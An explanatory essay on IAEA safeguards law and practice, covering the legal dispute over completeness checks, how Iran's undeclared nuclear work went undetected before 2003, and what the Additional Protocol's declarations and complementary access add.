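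Christopher Ford answered Joyner in a debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *"All" materials means all materials* (Ford 2012) relied, as its title suggests, on the wording of the agreement. Joyner's standard is that "all declared, safeguarded" material has stayed in peaceful use, but he added the word "declared". The terms Joyner appeals to also include paragraphs 73 and 77, which provide for access to other places. They make that access difficult, but they would have little purpose if inspectors had no role outside declared sites.

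The usual answer to Joyner's question about the Protocol is that the agreement obliges the IAEA to check completeness but gives it few tools to do so, and the Protocol provides more. The dates support this answer. The Board asked for completeness checks in South Africa in 1991 and in North Korea in 1993, before the IAEA launched Programme 93+2 that December. Joyner can reply that for 20 years inspectors had behaved as if his reading were right. But they may have kept to declared plants for practical reasons, and their failure to use a power is fairly weak evidence that they lacked it.

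Joyner's argument about the 1995 meeting is stronger. The record he quotes does not show the Board approving anything, and it was a poor example for the IAEA to choose. Defenders of the IAEA maintain that the Board went on to approve the summing-up, and the IAEA later added the next record in the series to its footnote. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) rejected the new citation too, again arguing that Board decisions cannot settle what the agreement means. However, none of the delegates Joyner quotes denied that the IAEA should check that declarations are complete. Brazil's delegate even supported improving the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared material.

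Joyner accepts that undeclared activities could breach international law, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he does not think it is the IAEA's job to investigate them. The dispute is therefore about whether inspectors may look for undeclared material. Even if they may not, Iran still had to report the uranium it imported in 1991. The agreement's text favours the IAEA, mainly because of the word "all" and the provisions on special inspections, but Joyner is right that it gives inspectors few rights to search.

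Some critics accept a compromise in which the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared work but may not search for them. Whether the agency found such work would then depend on luck or on other governments' intelligence. In 1995 Blix compared this to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

### What the IAEA is willing to conclude

Another objection is that inspectors can't prove a negative, since there could always be another building they haven't visited. Blix conceded this, telling the Board that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

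The agreement does not require certainty, though. Under paragraph 19, the Board must take account of "the degree of assurance" that safeguards have provided, and even the check on the 60 fuel assemblies gave only a probability. Inspectors can look for signs of undeclared work and become more confident as they fail to find any. They did this in Iraq in 2003, and the IAEA correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the country had not restarted its work on nuclear weapons. But the Security Council had given inspectors there special powers, so the case is weak evidence of how confident they could be under an ordinary safeguards agreement.

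The IAEA looks for signs of undeclared nuclear activities in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its policy, however, is not to report that a state has no undeclared activities unless an Additional Protocol is in force, because it does not think its other rights of access can support such a finding. It normally concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use if a state has no Protocol, but once one is in force it may eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

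The IAEA's August 2012 report on Iran followed this policy. It confirmed that Iran had not diverted declared material, but added that the IAEA could not give credible assurance about undeclared material and activities, partly because Iran was not applying the Protocol. This was one of the statements that Joyner considered unlawful. But the IAEA withholds that assurance from every state without a Protocol, so withholding it from Iran was not in itself a finding that Iran was hiding something.

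Having a Protocol does not guarantee the broader conclusion. In June 2026, the EU (2026) told the Board that the IAEA had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force. The IAEA had drawn the conclusion for the same number of states for 2024, when 182 states had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had Protocols. The other 45 were not eligible for the conclusion because they had no Protocol in force.

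A state can also lose the broader conclusion. The IAEA again could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency still drew the narrower conclusion and found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

At key Iranian facilities, inspectors could no longer check even whether Iran's declaration of its nuclear material was still correct. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that the IAEA drew no conclusion for 2025 about the previously declared material there, including the highly enriched uranium.

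## How Iran's activities escaped inspection before 2003

Three reports to the IAEA's Board in June, August and November 2003 describe most of what inspectors had missed in Iran since 1974. Iran did not have to declare some of this work, or did not have to declare it yet, and it hid the rest in breach of its safeguards agreement.

Iran could keep its largest projects secret without breaking the agreement. The experiments it hid illegally mostly used only kilograms of uranium, but the IAEA wrote in November that they concerned "the most sensitive aspects of the nuclear fuel cycle", including enrichment and reprocessing.

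### Work that Iran never had to declare

Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building the heavy water plant at Arak. Officials said that in the 1980s, when they did not know whether enrichment would work, they had considered a power reactor that could run on natural uranium. They said that they no longer needed heavy water because enrichment had succeeded, and that they were not sure they would finish the plant. On 5 May, however, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to build a 40-megawatt heavy water reactor at Arak.

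The plant was about the right size for that reactor. According to figures Iran provided in August, the reactor needed 80 to 90 tonnes of heavy water to start and less than a tonne a year after that. The plant would produce 8 tonnes a year, enough to supply the first load in ten or eleven years. By October, Iran had begun building a second production line of the same size, and with both lines the first load would take five or six years. Inspectors who knew about the plant could have guessed that Iran was planning a large reactor. But they could not have discovered the plant from the IAEA's accounts, because no uranium would pass through it.

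Much of the centrifuge programme fell outside the agreement for the same reason. In August 2003, Iran said it had decided to start the programme in 1985, had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and had obtained about 2,000 components from abroad. The work took place mainly at the premises of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran until 1997, and then at Kalaye Electric. In October, Iran added that it had first tested centrifuges with gas in 1998, using xenon, which is not nuclear material, and had begun using uranium gas in 1999.

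If this is true, Iran had no duty to declare the centrifuge work itself for about 14 years. But Iran had changed its account before. In February, it had said that the programme began in 1997 and relied on published information, and that it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium.

The Congressional Research Service, citing former officials, reported in 2012 that the United States had known about at least some of Iran's secret nuclear activities before an exile group described them in August 2002. The IAEA had also expressed concern before then that Iran was not providing all the relevant information, but it had never found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement.

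### Plants that Iran did not have to declare yet

An enrichment plant is a nuclear facility, so Iran would eventually have to give the IAEA design information on both plants at Natanz. Article 42 of its safeguards agreement requires this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. It leaves the exact deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules the IAEA and a state work out for applying the agreement.

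The 1976 wording of Code 3.1 required a state to tell inspectors about a new facility "normally no later than 180 days" before the facility was due to receive nuclear material (Acton 2009, *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*). A state could therefore spend years building a plant and installing centrifuges before it had to tell the inspectors.

Iran was well within the rule on the commercial plant at Natanz. Even if uranium had arrived on 1 January 2005, earlier than Iran's plans allowed, the design information would not have been due until 5 July 2004. Iran could therefore have left the plant undeclared for another 16 months after ElBaradei's visit in February 2003.

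By the time ElBaradei visited, Iran had already missed the deadline for providing design information on the pilot plant, and workers had installed more than 100 centrifuge casings there. The information was due 180 days before the plant's scheduled start. Iran gave that date only as June 2003, which puts the deadline no later than 1 January 2003. Counting back from the day Iran first used uranium at the plant gives 27 December 2002. Iran provided preliminary design information on the two plants in May 2003.

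The IAEA did not count this as a breach, although its June report lists late design information for two facilities in Tehran. The agency did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the word "normally" left some room for exceptions. It may also have mattered that Iran had agreed to a visit in October 2002, before the deadline, and that nobody outside Iran knew whether the June date had already been set in December. Inspectors still had some time to prepare, because they visited Natanz several times and took samples before uranium went into the first centrifuge.

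Iran had given much earlier notice of another plant, the uranium conversion facility at Isfahan. It sent the IAEA preliminary design information in July 2000, more than three years before the first part of the plant was due to start. The IAEA therefore knew that Iran planned to make 200 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) a year, but Iran had said the UF6 would be enriched abroad. It acknowledged that it meant to enrich the uranium at home only after it declared the Natanz plants. Even early design information can mislead inspectors if the state gives a false account of the plant's purpose.

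On 26 February 2003, Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which ties the deadline to the decision to build. According to Acton, the IAEA had introduced it because 180 days was too little time to plan safeguards. He adds that the change was not part of the Additional Protocol, although people often confuse the two. The IAEA could therefore close this gap under Iran's existing agreement, if Iran consented.

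The new rule soon gave inspectors a reason to ask about Arak, a discussion Iran could have put off for years under the old rule. Iran said the planned reactor would produce medical and industrial isotopes, but the drawings it showed inspectors in July included no hot cells, the heavily shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control. Press reports described Iranian attempts to buy windows and manipulators for such rooms. The IAEA told Iran that a design for the hot cells must already exist and that Iran should have declared it, at least in preliminary form. In October, Iran acknowledged that it planned two hot cells, and on 1 November it confirmed tentative plans for another building with more.

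Iran announced in March 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. Acton replies that parliament had not ratified the original rule either, and that Article 39 allows changes only by agreement between Iran and the IAEA. Iran used the old rule to defend its failure to declare the Fordow enrichment plant near Qom until September 2009. In March 2009, the IAEA's legal adviser had called Iran's failure to provide design information for its reactors inconsistent with its obligations, but doubted that this in itself amounted to non-compliance. FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024) describes an IAEA finding that Iran had broken the modified rule again, this time over a new power reactor.

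### The uranium imported in 1991

Iran had no such excuse for the uranium it imported in 1991. The imports were about 1,000 kilograms of UF6, 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride (UF4) and 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide, all pure enough for fuel or enrichment.

The IAEA learned about the shipment from the country that had sold the uranium, but did not name that country. It had asked the country's government several times about transfers to Iran, and the government confirmed them shortly before ElBaradei's visit. When the IAEA raised the matter, Iran admitted receiving the uranium.

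Hassan Rouhani, who took charge of Iran's nuclear case later that year, gave a somewhat different account. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani 2005), he told an Iranian audience that other countries had already informed the IAEA about most of the activities Iran had not reported. China, for example, had told Iran that it had reported their joint projects. If Rouhani was right, the IAEA may have had better leads than its reports suggest. But according to the June report, the IAEA had suspicions about this shipment for some time before it had confirmation.

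Iran argued that it had not needed to report the uranium because the total was less than one effective kilogram. This unit weights nuclear material roughly by its importance for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while natural uranium counts for only a ten-thousandth of its weight. The compounds Iran imported weighed 1.8 tonnes and contained about 1,340 kilograms of uranium:

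1,340 × 0.0001 = 0.134 effective kilograms

Iran did the arithmetic correctly but misread the agreement. Article 34(c) required it to report uranium of this purity in any amount. Article 95 also requires advance notice to the IAEA of any import above one effective kilogram. Iran treated that threshold as if it applied to all reporting. On that reading, a state could have imported nearly 10 tonnes of natural uranium, almost a significant quantity, without reporting it.

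The quantity was small for a weapons programme, but the IAEA called it "not insignificant" for research. The UF6 was especially revealing because it is used mainly for enrichment, and Iran had declared no enrichment plant. If Iran had reported the shipment in 1991, inspectors would have had good reason to ask about enrichment eight years before Iran first put uranium gas into a centrifuge.

Iran had turned most of the UF4, 376.6 kilograms, into uranium metal in 113 experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, although neither its light water reactors nor its planned heavy water reactor needed metal fuel. In July 2003, Iran said that in the early 1990s it had not yet decided which type of reactor to build, and that the metal could also serve as radiation shielding. In October, it admitted that it had also wanted the metal for laser enrichment.

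### Uranium that Iran reported as lost

Inspectors had a better chance of detecting some of the other experiments, because Iran carried them out at inspected sites or with uranium it had already reported. From 1981 to 1993, it made nearly all the compounds used in uranium conversion, in kilogram quantities, at its nuclear centres in Tehran and Isfahan. It had imported the uranium in 1977, 1982 and 1991. In 1978, the IAEA exempted the 1977 uranium from safeguards at Iran's request, and the exemption lasted 20 years.

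Iran disclosed two of the Isfahan laboratories during an IAEA visit in 1993 and formally reported them in 1998. That year it also described some of its past experiments there and reported part of the uranium as process losses, meaning material lost in waste or equipment during work. In 2003, it emerged that Iran had used some of this "lost" uranium in other experiments. Iran gave similar false accounts of part of the 1991 shipment.

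| Uranium | Iran's earlier explanation | What Iran later admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg of depleted uranium dioxide, imported in 1977 | Fuel research had lost 13.1 kg | Iran irradiated about 6.9 kg of this in the Tehran Research Reactor and used 1.2 kg to make UF4 |
| 531 tonnes of natural uranium concentrate, imported in 1982 | Experiments had lost 45 kg of the 85 kg processed | Iran made 12.2 kg of uranium dioxide from the "lost" concentrate and used it to make UF4 |
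| 402 kg of UF4, imported in 1991 | Processing had lost about 9.4 kg | Iran turned this into about 6.5 kg of UF6 |
| 1,005 kg of UF6, imported in 1991 | Leaking valves had lost 1.9 kg | Iran used this to test centrifuges |

A state can defeat material accounting simply by recording a false loss. Suppose a laboratory starts with 50 kilograms of uranium dioxide and secretly removes 13.1 kilograms. Inspectors who weigh the remaining 36.9 kilograms will ask about the gap unless the state has recorded the missing material as a process loss. In that case, the books also show 36.9 kilograms, and the material unaccounted for is zero.

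Iran declared losses of about a quarter of the uranium dioxide in the fuel research and more than half of the concentrate it had processed. Small experiments can be wasteful, so these figures don't prove that Iran was lying, but they would have justified a close look at the waste. The losses were still tiny compared with a significant quantity, so inspectors could meet all their detection goals without noticing a false loss of 45 kilograms.

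In these cases, safeguards failed to check the correctness of Iran's declarations as well as their completeness, because Iran had reported the material but falsified what happened to it. The UK government's *'As Delivered' UK Statement* (2003) to the Board twice mentioned that Iran had used uranium it had previously declared as a process loss.

A chemical analysis discredited Iran's account of its uranium conversion work. From February to July 2003, Iran repeatedly denied making UF4 or UF6 in experiments and claimed it had designed the Isfahan conversion plant from a foreign supplier's drawings and test reports. IAEA experts found this implausible because Iran had thoroughly tested the easier stages of the process. Inspectors then took samples to check what Iran had done with the 1991 uranium. In July, the analysis showed depleted UF4 mixed with the natural UF4.

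Depleted uranium contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Iran's declared inventory included no depleted UF4, so the depleted UF4 could not have come from the declared experiments. On 19 August, Iran acknowledged that it had made UF4 in a Tehran laboratory from depleted uranium imported in 1977. On 9 October, it admitted to the much longer series of conversion experiments. Ordinary verification worked well here, but only after Iran had disclosed the 1991 import and given inspectors material to sample.

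### Plutonium and lasers

The Tehran Research Reactor was under safeguards when Iran used it to irradiate uranium from one of the supposed losses. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran placed capsules containing a total of about 7 kilograms of depleted uranium dioxide in the reactor, typically for two weeks at a time. It processed 3 kilograms in shielded glove boxes at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre to separate the plutonium and stored the remaining 4 kilograms there. It reported neither the irradiation nor the plutonium to the IAEA.

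Inspectors were supposed to look for undeclared production in research reactors, so they missed Iran's plutonium experiment at one of the places where they had the best chance of finding it. But Iran put the amount of separated plutonium at 200 micrograms, about one forty-millionth of a significant quantity, and checks designed to find enough plutonium for a bomb could easily have missed it. The experiment still mattered because it gave Iran experience in the chemistry of reprocessing, which Iran told the IAEA was one of its purposes.

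Iran's laser programme used a different undeclared import, 50 kilograms of natural uranium metal that came with equipment under a 1991 contract. Iran used 8 kilograms in enrichment experiments in Tehran in 1999 and 2000, and another 22 kilograms at Lashkar Ab'ad, a site west of the capital, between October 2002 and early 2003. According to Iran, the equipment reached and slightly exceeded the contracted enrichment level of 3 per cent uranium-235, but it was designed to produce only milligrams.

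The experiments at Lashkar Ab'ad ended only weeks before ElBaradei's visit in February 2003. In May, the IAEA asked about the site because of published allegations, and that month Iran dismantled the equipment and moved it to a store at Karaj. When inspectors visited on 12 August, Iranian officials described the laboratory as a centre for other laser research. A week later, Iran wrote that the only relevant work had been a student's thesis on a gas that contains no uranium.

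Inspectors took samples at Lashkar Ab'ad on 6 October. In the store they also saw a vacuum vessel about five metres long, which Iranian officials assured them had never been used. Iran admitted to the enrichment programme in a letter dated 21 October and showed inspectors the equipment and the uranium metal a week later. It later acknowledged using the vessel in the experiments. The IAEA was still waiting for the sampling results in November, so Iran had admitted to the programme before the results could establish what had happened.

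### The tests at Kalaye Electric

In February 2003, Iran told the IAEA that the Kalaye Electric workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. Ford (2012), in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, a critical legal history by a former US official, recounts that Iran argued the agency had no jurisdiction there because no undeclared nuclear material was involved.

Iran also argued that only a Protocol would oblige it to allow visits and sampling at the workshop, an argument that had some merit if this account was true. But inspectors also used environmental sampling, which tests surfaces for traces of uranium, in countries without a Protocol. They took samples at the Natanz pilot plant from March 2003 as part of their standard practice for a new facility, and Iran cooperated. Iran and the inspectors disagreed about whether they could do the same in a building Iran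 had not declared.

Iran gradually allowed more access. In March, it let inspectors into part of the site but kept them out of one workshop building, saying that the building was a store and that no keys were available. They saw the whole workshop in May. During talks in July, Iran still refused to allow sampling, but it permitted sampling during a visit from 9 to 12 August. By then Iran had done considerable building work, which it said was to convert a store into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes could make the samples less reliable.

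The samples nevertheless contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. The IAEA told Iran on 16 September that the particles did not match anything in its declared inventory. Inspectors had already found highly enriched particles at Natanz, in samples taken before Iran introduced any uranium into the pilot plant. In August, Iran had blamed the Natanz particles on contaminated centrifuge parts bought abroad.

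Two other pieces of evidence also suggested that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium:

- **The missing gas:** In March, inspectors noticed that one of the small UF6 cylinders from 1991 was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves, and later that it might have evaporated because summer temperatures in the store reached 55°C. The IAEA doubted this on technical grounds.
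- **The centrifuges:** IAEA specialists who visited in June recognised the machines at Natanz as an early European design. The IAEA reported in August that, in their judgment, Iran could not have reached that level using only published information and computer simulations, without testing the process with UF6.

In the letter of 21 October, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with small amounts of UF6. It later explained that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kilograms and enriched uranium to 1.2 per cent. Inspectors asked for records, but there were no detailed technical or accounting reports, so the former head of the work gave them his personal notebooks. Iran had also told inspectors in early October that it had scrapped the centrifuges from Kalaye Electric, but it had stored them elsewhere in Tehran and showed them to inspectors at the end of the month.

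The admission showed that Iran should have declared Kalaye Electric and provided design information. The equipment was suitable for separating uranium isotopes on a pilot scale, and the agreement defines a plant that does this as a facility. Iran's claim that inspectors had no right to be there depended on a false description of the workshop.

The missing gas and the specialists' judgment were more direct evidence of the tests than the samples, which showed that Iran's account of the workshop was incomplete. Enrichment to 1.2 per cent could not have produced the highly enriched particles found in the samples. The particles came either from imported parts, as Iran maintained, or from something it had still not admitted. The IAEA was still investigating in November 2003.

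Rouhani later said that even Iran's technical staff were not fully aware that the imported machines were contaminated. He recalled that "we were happy" when inspectors came to take samples, because officials expected the results to show that Iran had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This may explain why Iran eventually allowed sampling, but it fits less well with the months of refusal and the building work at Kalaye Electric.

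Political pressure also contributed to Iran's disclosure. On 12 September, the Board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures and cooperate fully. Rouhani said that disclosing everything could send the case to the Security Council, but that the Board could also refer Iran for defying the resolution if it did not. Iran made its disclosure after Britain, France and Germany promised to resist a referral. Rouhani added that the IAEA had already learned from a student's dissertation and a scientific journal article about some tests that Iran had thought were secret.

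### Iran's defence of its conduct

Iran set out a general defence on 21 November 2003, in a document that Iran Watch reproduced as *Ministry's Response to IAEA Report* (2003). Iran argued that its failures had been "procedural, not substantive", since it had not diverted any nuclear material to weapons. It added that the amounts were small, that it had since corrected the failures, and that the IAEA had so far found no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. Iran also objected to the word "breach", which it said did not appear in the agency's governing documents.

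Iran blamed other governments for the secrecy. It argued that for 25 years they had cancelled contracts and denied it nuclear technology it was entitled to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said this had forced it to buy through unofficial channels, and that it had failed to report some of its work only to avoid further obstruction.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Suppliers had withdrawn from several of Iran's projects, including the conversion plant in 1997 and part of the laser programme, for which they could not get export licences. In his 2005 speech, Rouhani said Western pressure to deny Iran materials was one reason for the initial secrecy. But he also acknowledged that secrecy had been the plan, saying "this never was supposed to be in the open". He thought Iran would have had far fewer problems if it had announced its plants from the beginning.

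Fear of export controls could explain why Iran kept quiet about Natanz before the deadline. It does not excuse the failure to report imported uranium, because the safeguards agreement has no exception for states that have trouble buying technology. It is also hard to call an invented leak and false process losses "procedural." The IAEA relies on states' reports to track nuclear material, so false reports make it much harder for inspectors to establish whether a state has diverted any.

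Iran had a stronger case when it pointed out that the IAEA had not found a weapons programme. The November report confirmed this but added that, given Iran's history of concealment, it would take time to conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iranian military bodies had been working to develop nuclear weapons until autumn 2003, but they gave no details of the programme.

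The Board took almost two years to rule on the breaches described in the November 2003 report. On 24 September 2005, it found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance under the IAEA's Statute. Ford argues that the Statute required the Board to report Iran to the Security Council as soon as the breaches were clear, and that the agency violated its own rules by waiting until February 2006. Britain had defended the delay in November 2003, telling the Board that its immediate priority was to build on Iran's new cooperation. It warned that it would support a report to the Security Council if there were further significant breaches or evidence of more concealment.

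## What the Additional Protocol adds

In December 1993, more than nine years before ElBaradei saw Natanz, the IAEA launched Programme 93+2 to turn the lessons of Iraq into reforms. It chose the name because it planned to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carlson and colleagues explain that the programme split the reforms into two parts, according to whether the IAEA already had the legal authority to carry them out.

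The IAEA could carry out Part I under its existing authority. It could analyse more information about each country, ask for design information earlier and recheck it later, take environmental samples at declared facilities, and make some inspections unannounced. These steps either required no access to the country or applied only to places inspectors could already enter. That limit mattered in Iran, where inspectors took samples at the declared Natanz plant five months before Iran let them do so at Kalaye Electric.

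Part II consisted mainly of wider declarations and access to places beyond the declared facilities. The IAEA thought it needed states' explicit consent for these measures, or at least that it would be better to have it. States also had to make sure their own laws allowed them to comply, for example by letting officials collect information from private companies. In 1996 the Board set up a committee to negotiate the new measures. The committee decided to add a protocol to each state's existing agreement instead of replacing the agreement, and the Board approved the model text in May 1997.

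According to the foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), an Additional Protocol with a state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement must contain all the measures in the model. The five nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept.

### The expanded declaration

Under the safeguards agreement, a state reports mostly on nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Article 2 of the Protocol also requires the state to report much of the research, industry and trade that a nuclear programme depends on. Most of this information is due within 180 days of the Protocol coming into force, and the state must update it by 15 May each year.

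The state has to describe its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle and say where it takes place, even if the work involves no nuclear material. This covers any work that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, including work abroad. Private research is covered only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain radioactive waste, and the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it. Article 18 excludes theoretical and basic scientific research. A physicist who studies how uranium atoms absorb light is probably doing basic science, while an engineer who uses the results to design an enrichment machine is not. Many cases in between are open to argument, and the state makes the first decision about what to report.

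For each nuclear site, the state must supply a map and describe every building, listing the contents if they aren't obvious from the description. The state draws the site's boundary and might be tempted to draw it too narrowly. But the definition of a site also includes nearby installations that provide essential services, such as waste treatment, and the IAEA can ask about places outside the boundary that it thinks are connected with the work inside.

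Annex I lists 15 industrial activities that the state must report, with their location and scale. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that the list was meant to cover key chokepoints in the fuel cycle. The activities include producing heavy water and very pure graphite, manufacturing laser enrichment systems and building hot cells above a certain size. A state must therefore declare a heavy water plant even though no uranium passes through it.

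The list also covers the assembly of centrifuges and the manufacture of rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside them. It does not cover workshops that make only other centrifuge parts, such as bearings or casings, although the state might still have to report such a workshop as part of a research programme.

The Protocol also fills part of the gap at the start of the fuel cycle, where inspectors previously had no figure for a state's stockpile of impure uranium. The state reports the location, status and capacity of its uranium mines and concentration plants, and their total annual production. It also reports any place that holds more than 10 tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. If stocks of between 1 and 10 tonnes add up to more than 10 tonnes, it reports their total.

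Inspectors can use these figures to work out a rough balance. Suppose a country's mines produce 60 tonnes of uranium in a year, but exports, deliveries to a conversion plant and additions to declared stocks account for only 45 tonnes. The IAEA can then ask about the other 15. The Protocol doesn't require detailed accounts of this material, so small gaps would mean little. A state could also hide some uranium by keeping it in amounts below the reporting thresholds. Twelve stores of 0.9 tonnes each would hold 10.8 tonnes, more than a significant quantity, and the state would not have to report any of them as stocks.

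Annex II is a 42-page list of nuclear equipment and materials, from complete reactors to rotor tubes. Every quarter, the exporting state reports what it has shipped, how much, and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state has to confirm this only if the IAEA asks. An import may therefore go unnoticed if it comes from a smuggler or from a country with no Protocol.

Finally, the state provides its general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years. This could give inspectors much earlier notice of a new plant than the old 180-day rule. But the state only has to provide plans that the appropriate authorities have approved.

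### Complementary access

The Protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which means visits to places outside the ordinary inspection routine. Article 4 forbids the IAEA to check the new declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors do not work through it item by item as they do with a list of fuel assemblies. What they may do, and the reason they need, depends on the place:

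| Place | Reason for the visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a nuclear site | To check for undeclared material and activities; no suspicion needed | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Mines, concentration plants, and declared stocks of early-stage uranium, exempted material or certain waste | The same | Look around, take environmental samples, count and measure material, examine records of it |
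| Decommissioned nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site |
| Other declared research and manufacturing locations, and places that received listed equipment | To resolve a question or inconsistency about the declaration | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other location the IAEA specifies | The same | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the matter |

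In routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed strategic points. Under the Additional Protocol, they can also ask to see other buildings on a nuclear site without a specific reason for suspicion.

Elsewhere, the IAEA must give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It then sends written notice at least 24 hours in advance, stating its reasons and what the inspectors intend to do. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they need to give only two hours' notice to see another part of it, or less in exceptional circumstances.

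Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The state's officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. The state must also issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request, so that it can't use visa delays to hold up a visit.

A day's notice is long enough to move documents or a small piece of equipment, but removing every trace of uranium from a building is much harder, as Iran discovered at Kalaye Electric. The notice period therefore hinders inspectors less when they are looking for nuclear material than when they are looking for something that leaves no such traces.

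Under Article 7, the state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons. The state might cover a machine's control panel while inspectors take samples around it. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to provide credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, but the two sides could easily disagree about how much inspectors need to see for that.

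### Why inspectors still can't go anywhere at any time

People often mistake the Protocol for a right to inspect anywhere at any time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) describes short-notice visits to "any facility, declared or not" when inspectors suspect secret work. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* sets out the notice periods correctly, but it can leave a similar impression because it quotes "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" without the rest of the clause.

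Article 5.c of the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA access to any location it names in the country "to carry out location-specific environmental sampling", with no exemption for military bases. The IAEA must have a question or inconsistency to resolve, and inspectors may at first only collect samples at the location and in its immediate vicinity. They can look around only if the results do not resolve the question.

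The Protocol also makes an exception for a state that is "unable" to provide access, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA without delay at adjacent locations or by other means. The Protocol does not define "unable", so a government that doesn't want inspectors in a building could claim that it cannot let them in. If a state refuses outright, the IAEA cannot force entry, and the case goes to the Board, as it did with North Korea.

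Still, complementary access is much more practical than a special inspection. The state has already agreed to provide access, so the IAEA doesn't have to negotiate for it each time, and a request is less like a public accusation because the agency makes such visits in many countries. The IAEA also keeps the right to request a special inspection, which might let inspectors do more than take samples.

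Article 9 provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of places to look for signs of nuclear work across a whole region. They would not need to know where a suspected plant was. But the IAEA may not request this access until its Board has approved the method and the procedures and the agency has consulted the state. Without that approval, inspectors still need information that points to a particular place.

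### Weapons work without nuclear material

The Protocol's most serious omission is the work of turning nuclear material into a bomb. Its definition of fuel-cycle research covers conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, reprocessing and waste. Neither that definition nor the 15 activities in Annex I include designing a warhead, shaping conventional explosives to compress a core, or testing detonators. A state could do all of this without having to declare it under the Protocol, though the work might still break its promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to manufacture nuclear weapons.

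Inspectors probably also could not use complementary access to investigate, for example, a report that engineers were testing detonators at a military base. A visit to such a place must be based on a question about the information that Article 2 requires, which does not include anything about detonators. The IAEA would have a much stronger case if it had evidence that the engineers had used uranium in the tests, since the stated purpose of sampling is to help it reach conclusions about undeclared nuclear material and activities. Swab samples can pick up microscopic particles of uranium, but they would be of little help if the building had never contained any.

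General-purpose equipment is another gap. Many entries in Annex II cover only items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so an exporter would not have to report an ordinary machine tool, even if the buyer planned to make centrifuge parts with it.

### Comparing declarations with other evidence

The new declaration is useful even if inspectors never visit most of the places in it, because the IAEA can compare every entry with other evidence. A government with something to hide has to keep its entries consistent with each other, with other countries' reports and with satellite images.

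Suppose an exporting state reports that it sent 400 rotor tubes to an address in a country that has declared no centrifuge work. The IAEA asks the importing state to confirm the shipment, and the state must answer within 60 days. If the state confirms it, inspectors can ask to visit the address and see the production records, because the state's declaration does not explain what the tubes are for. If the state denies receiving the tubes, its account conflicts with the exporter's. Analysts can check satellite images for new construction or power lines at the address, and the IAEA can ask the state for an explanation and then send inspectors to take samples.

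Particles of enriched uranium would be strong evidence of undeclared work. Clean samples would prove less, since the tubes may not have been used with uranium yet. But inspectors would still not know where the tubes had gone, so they could then ask to look around.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency compares states' declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, trade information, commercial satellite images and open sources such as publications. The agency also uses satellite radar images, and it uses machine learning to help collect and sort information. It can send samples to a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories. Some of these laboratories are improving their ability to date uranium particles, which could help show whether a trace came from old work that the state has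 already admitted.

The IAEA decides where to concentrate its efforts by working out the routes each state could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimating how long each would take. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model undeclared plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity. The IAEA classes routes of two years or less as near-term, and it checks a route more intensively if it is shorter or involves more sensitive material. To check for undeclared steps on a route, it relies particularly on complementary access and on analysis at headquarters.

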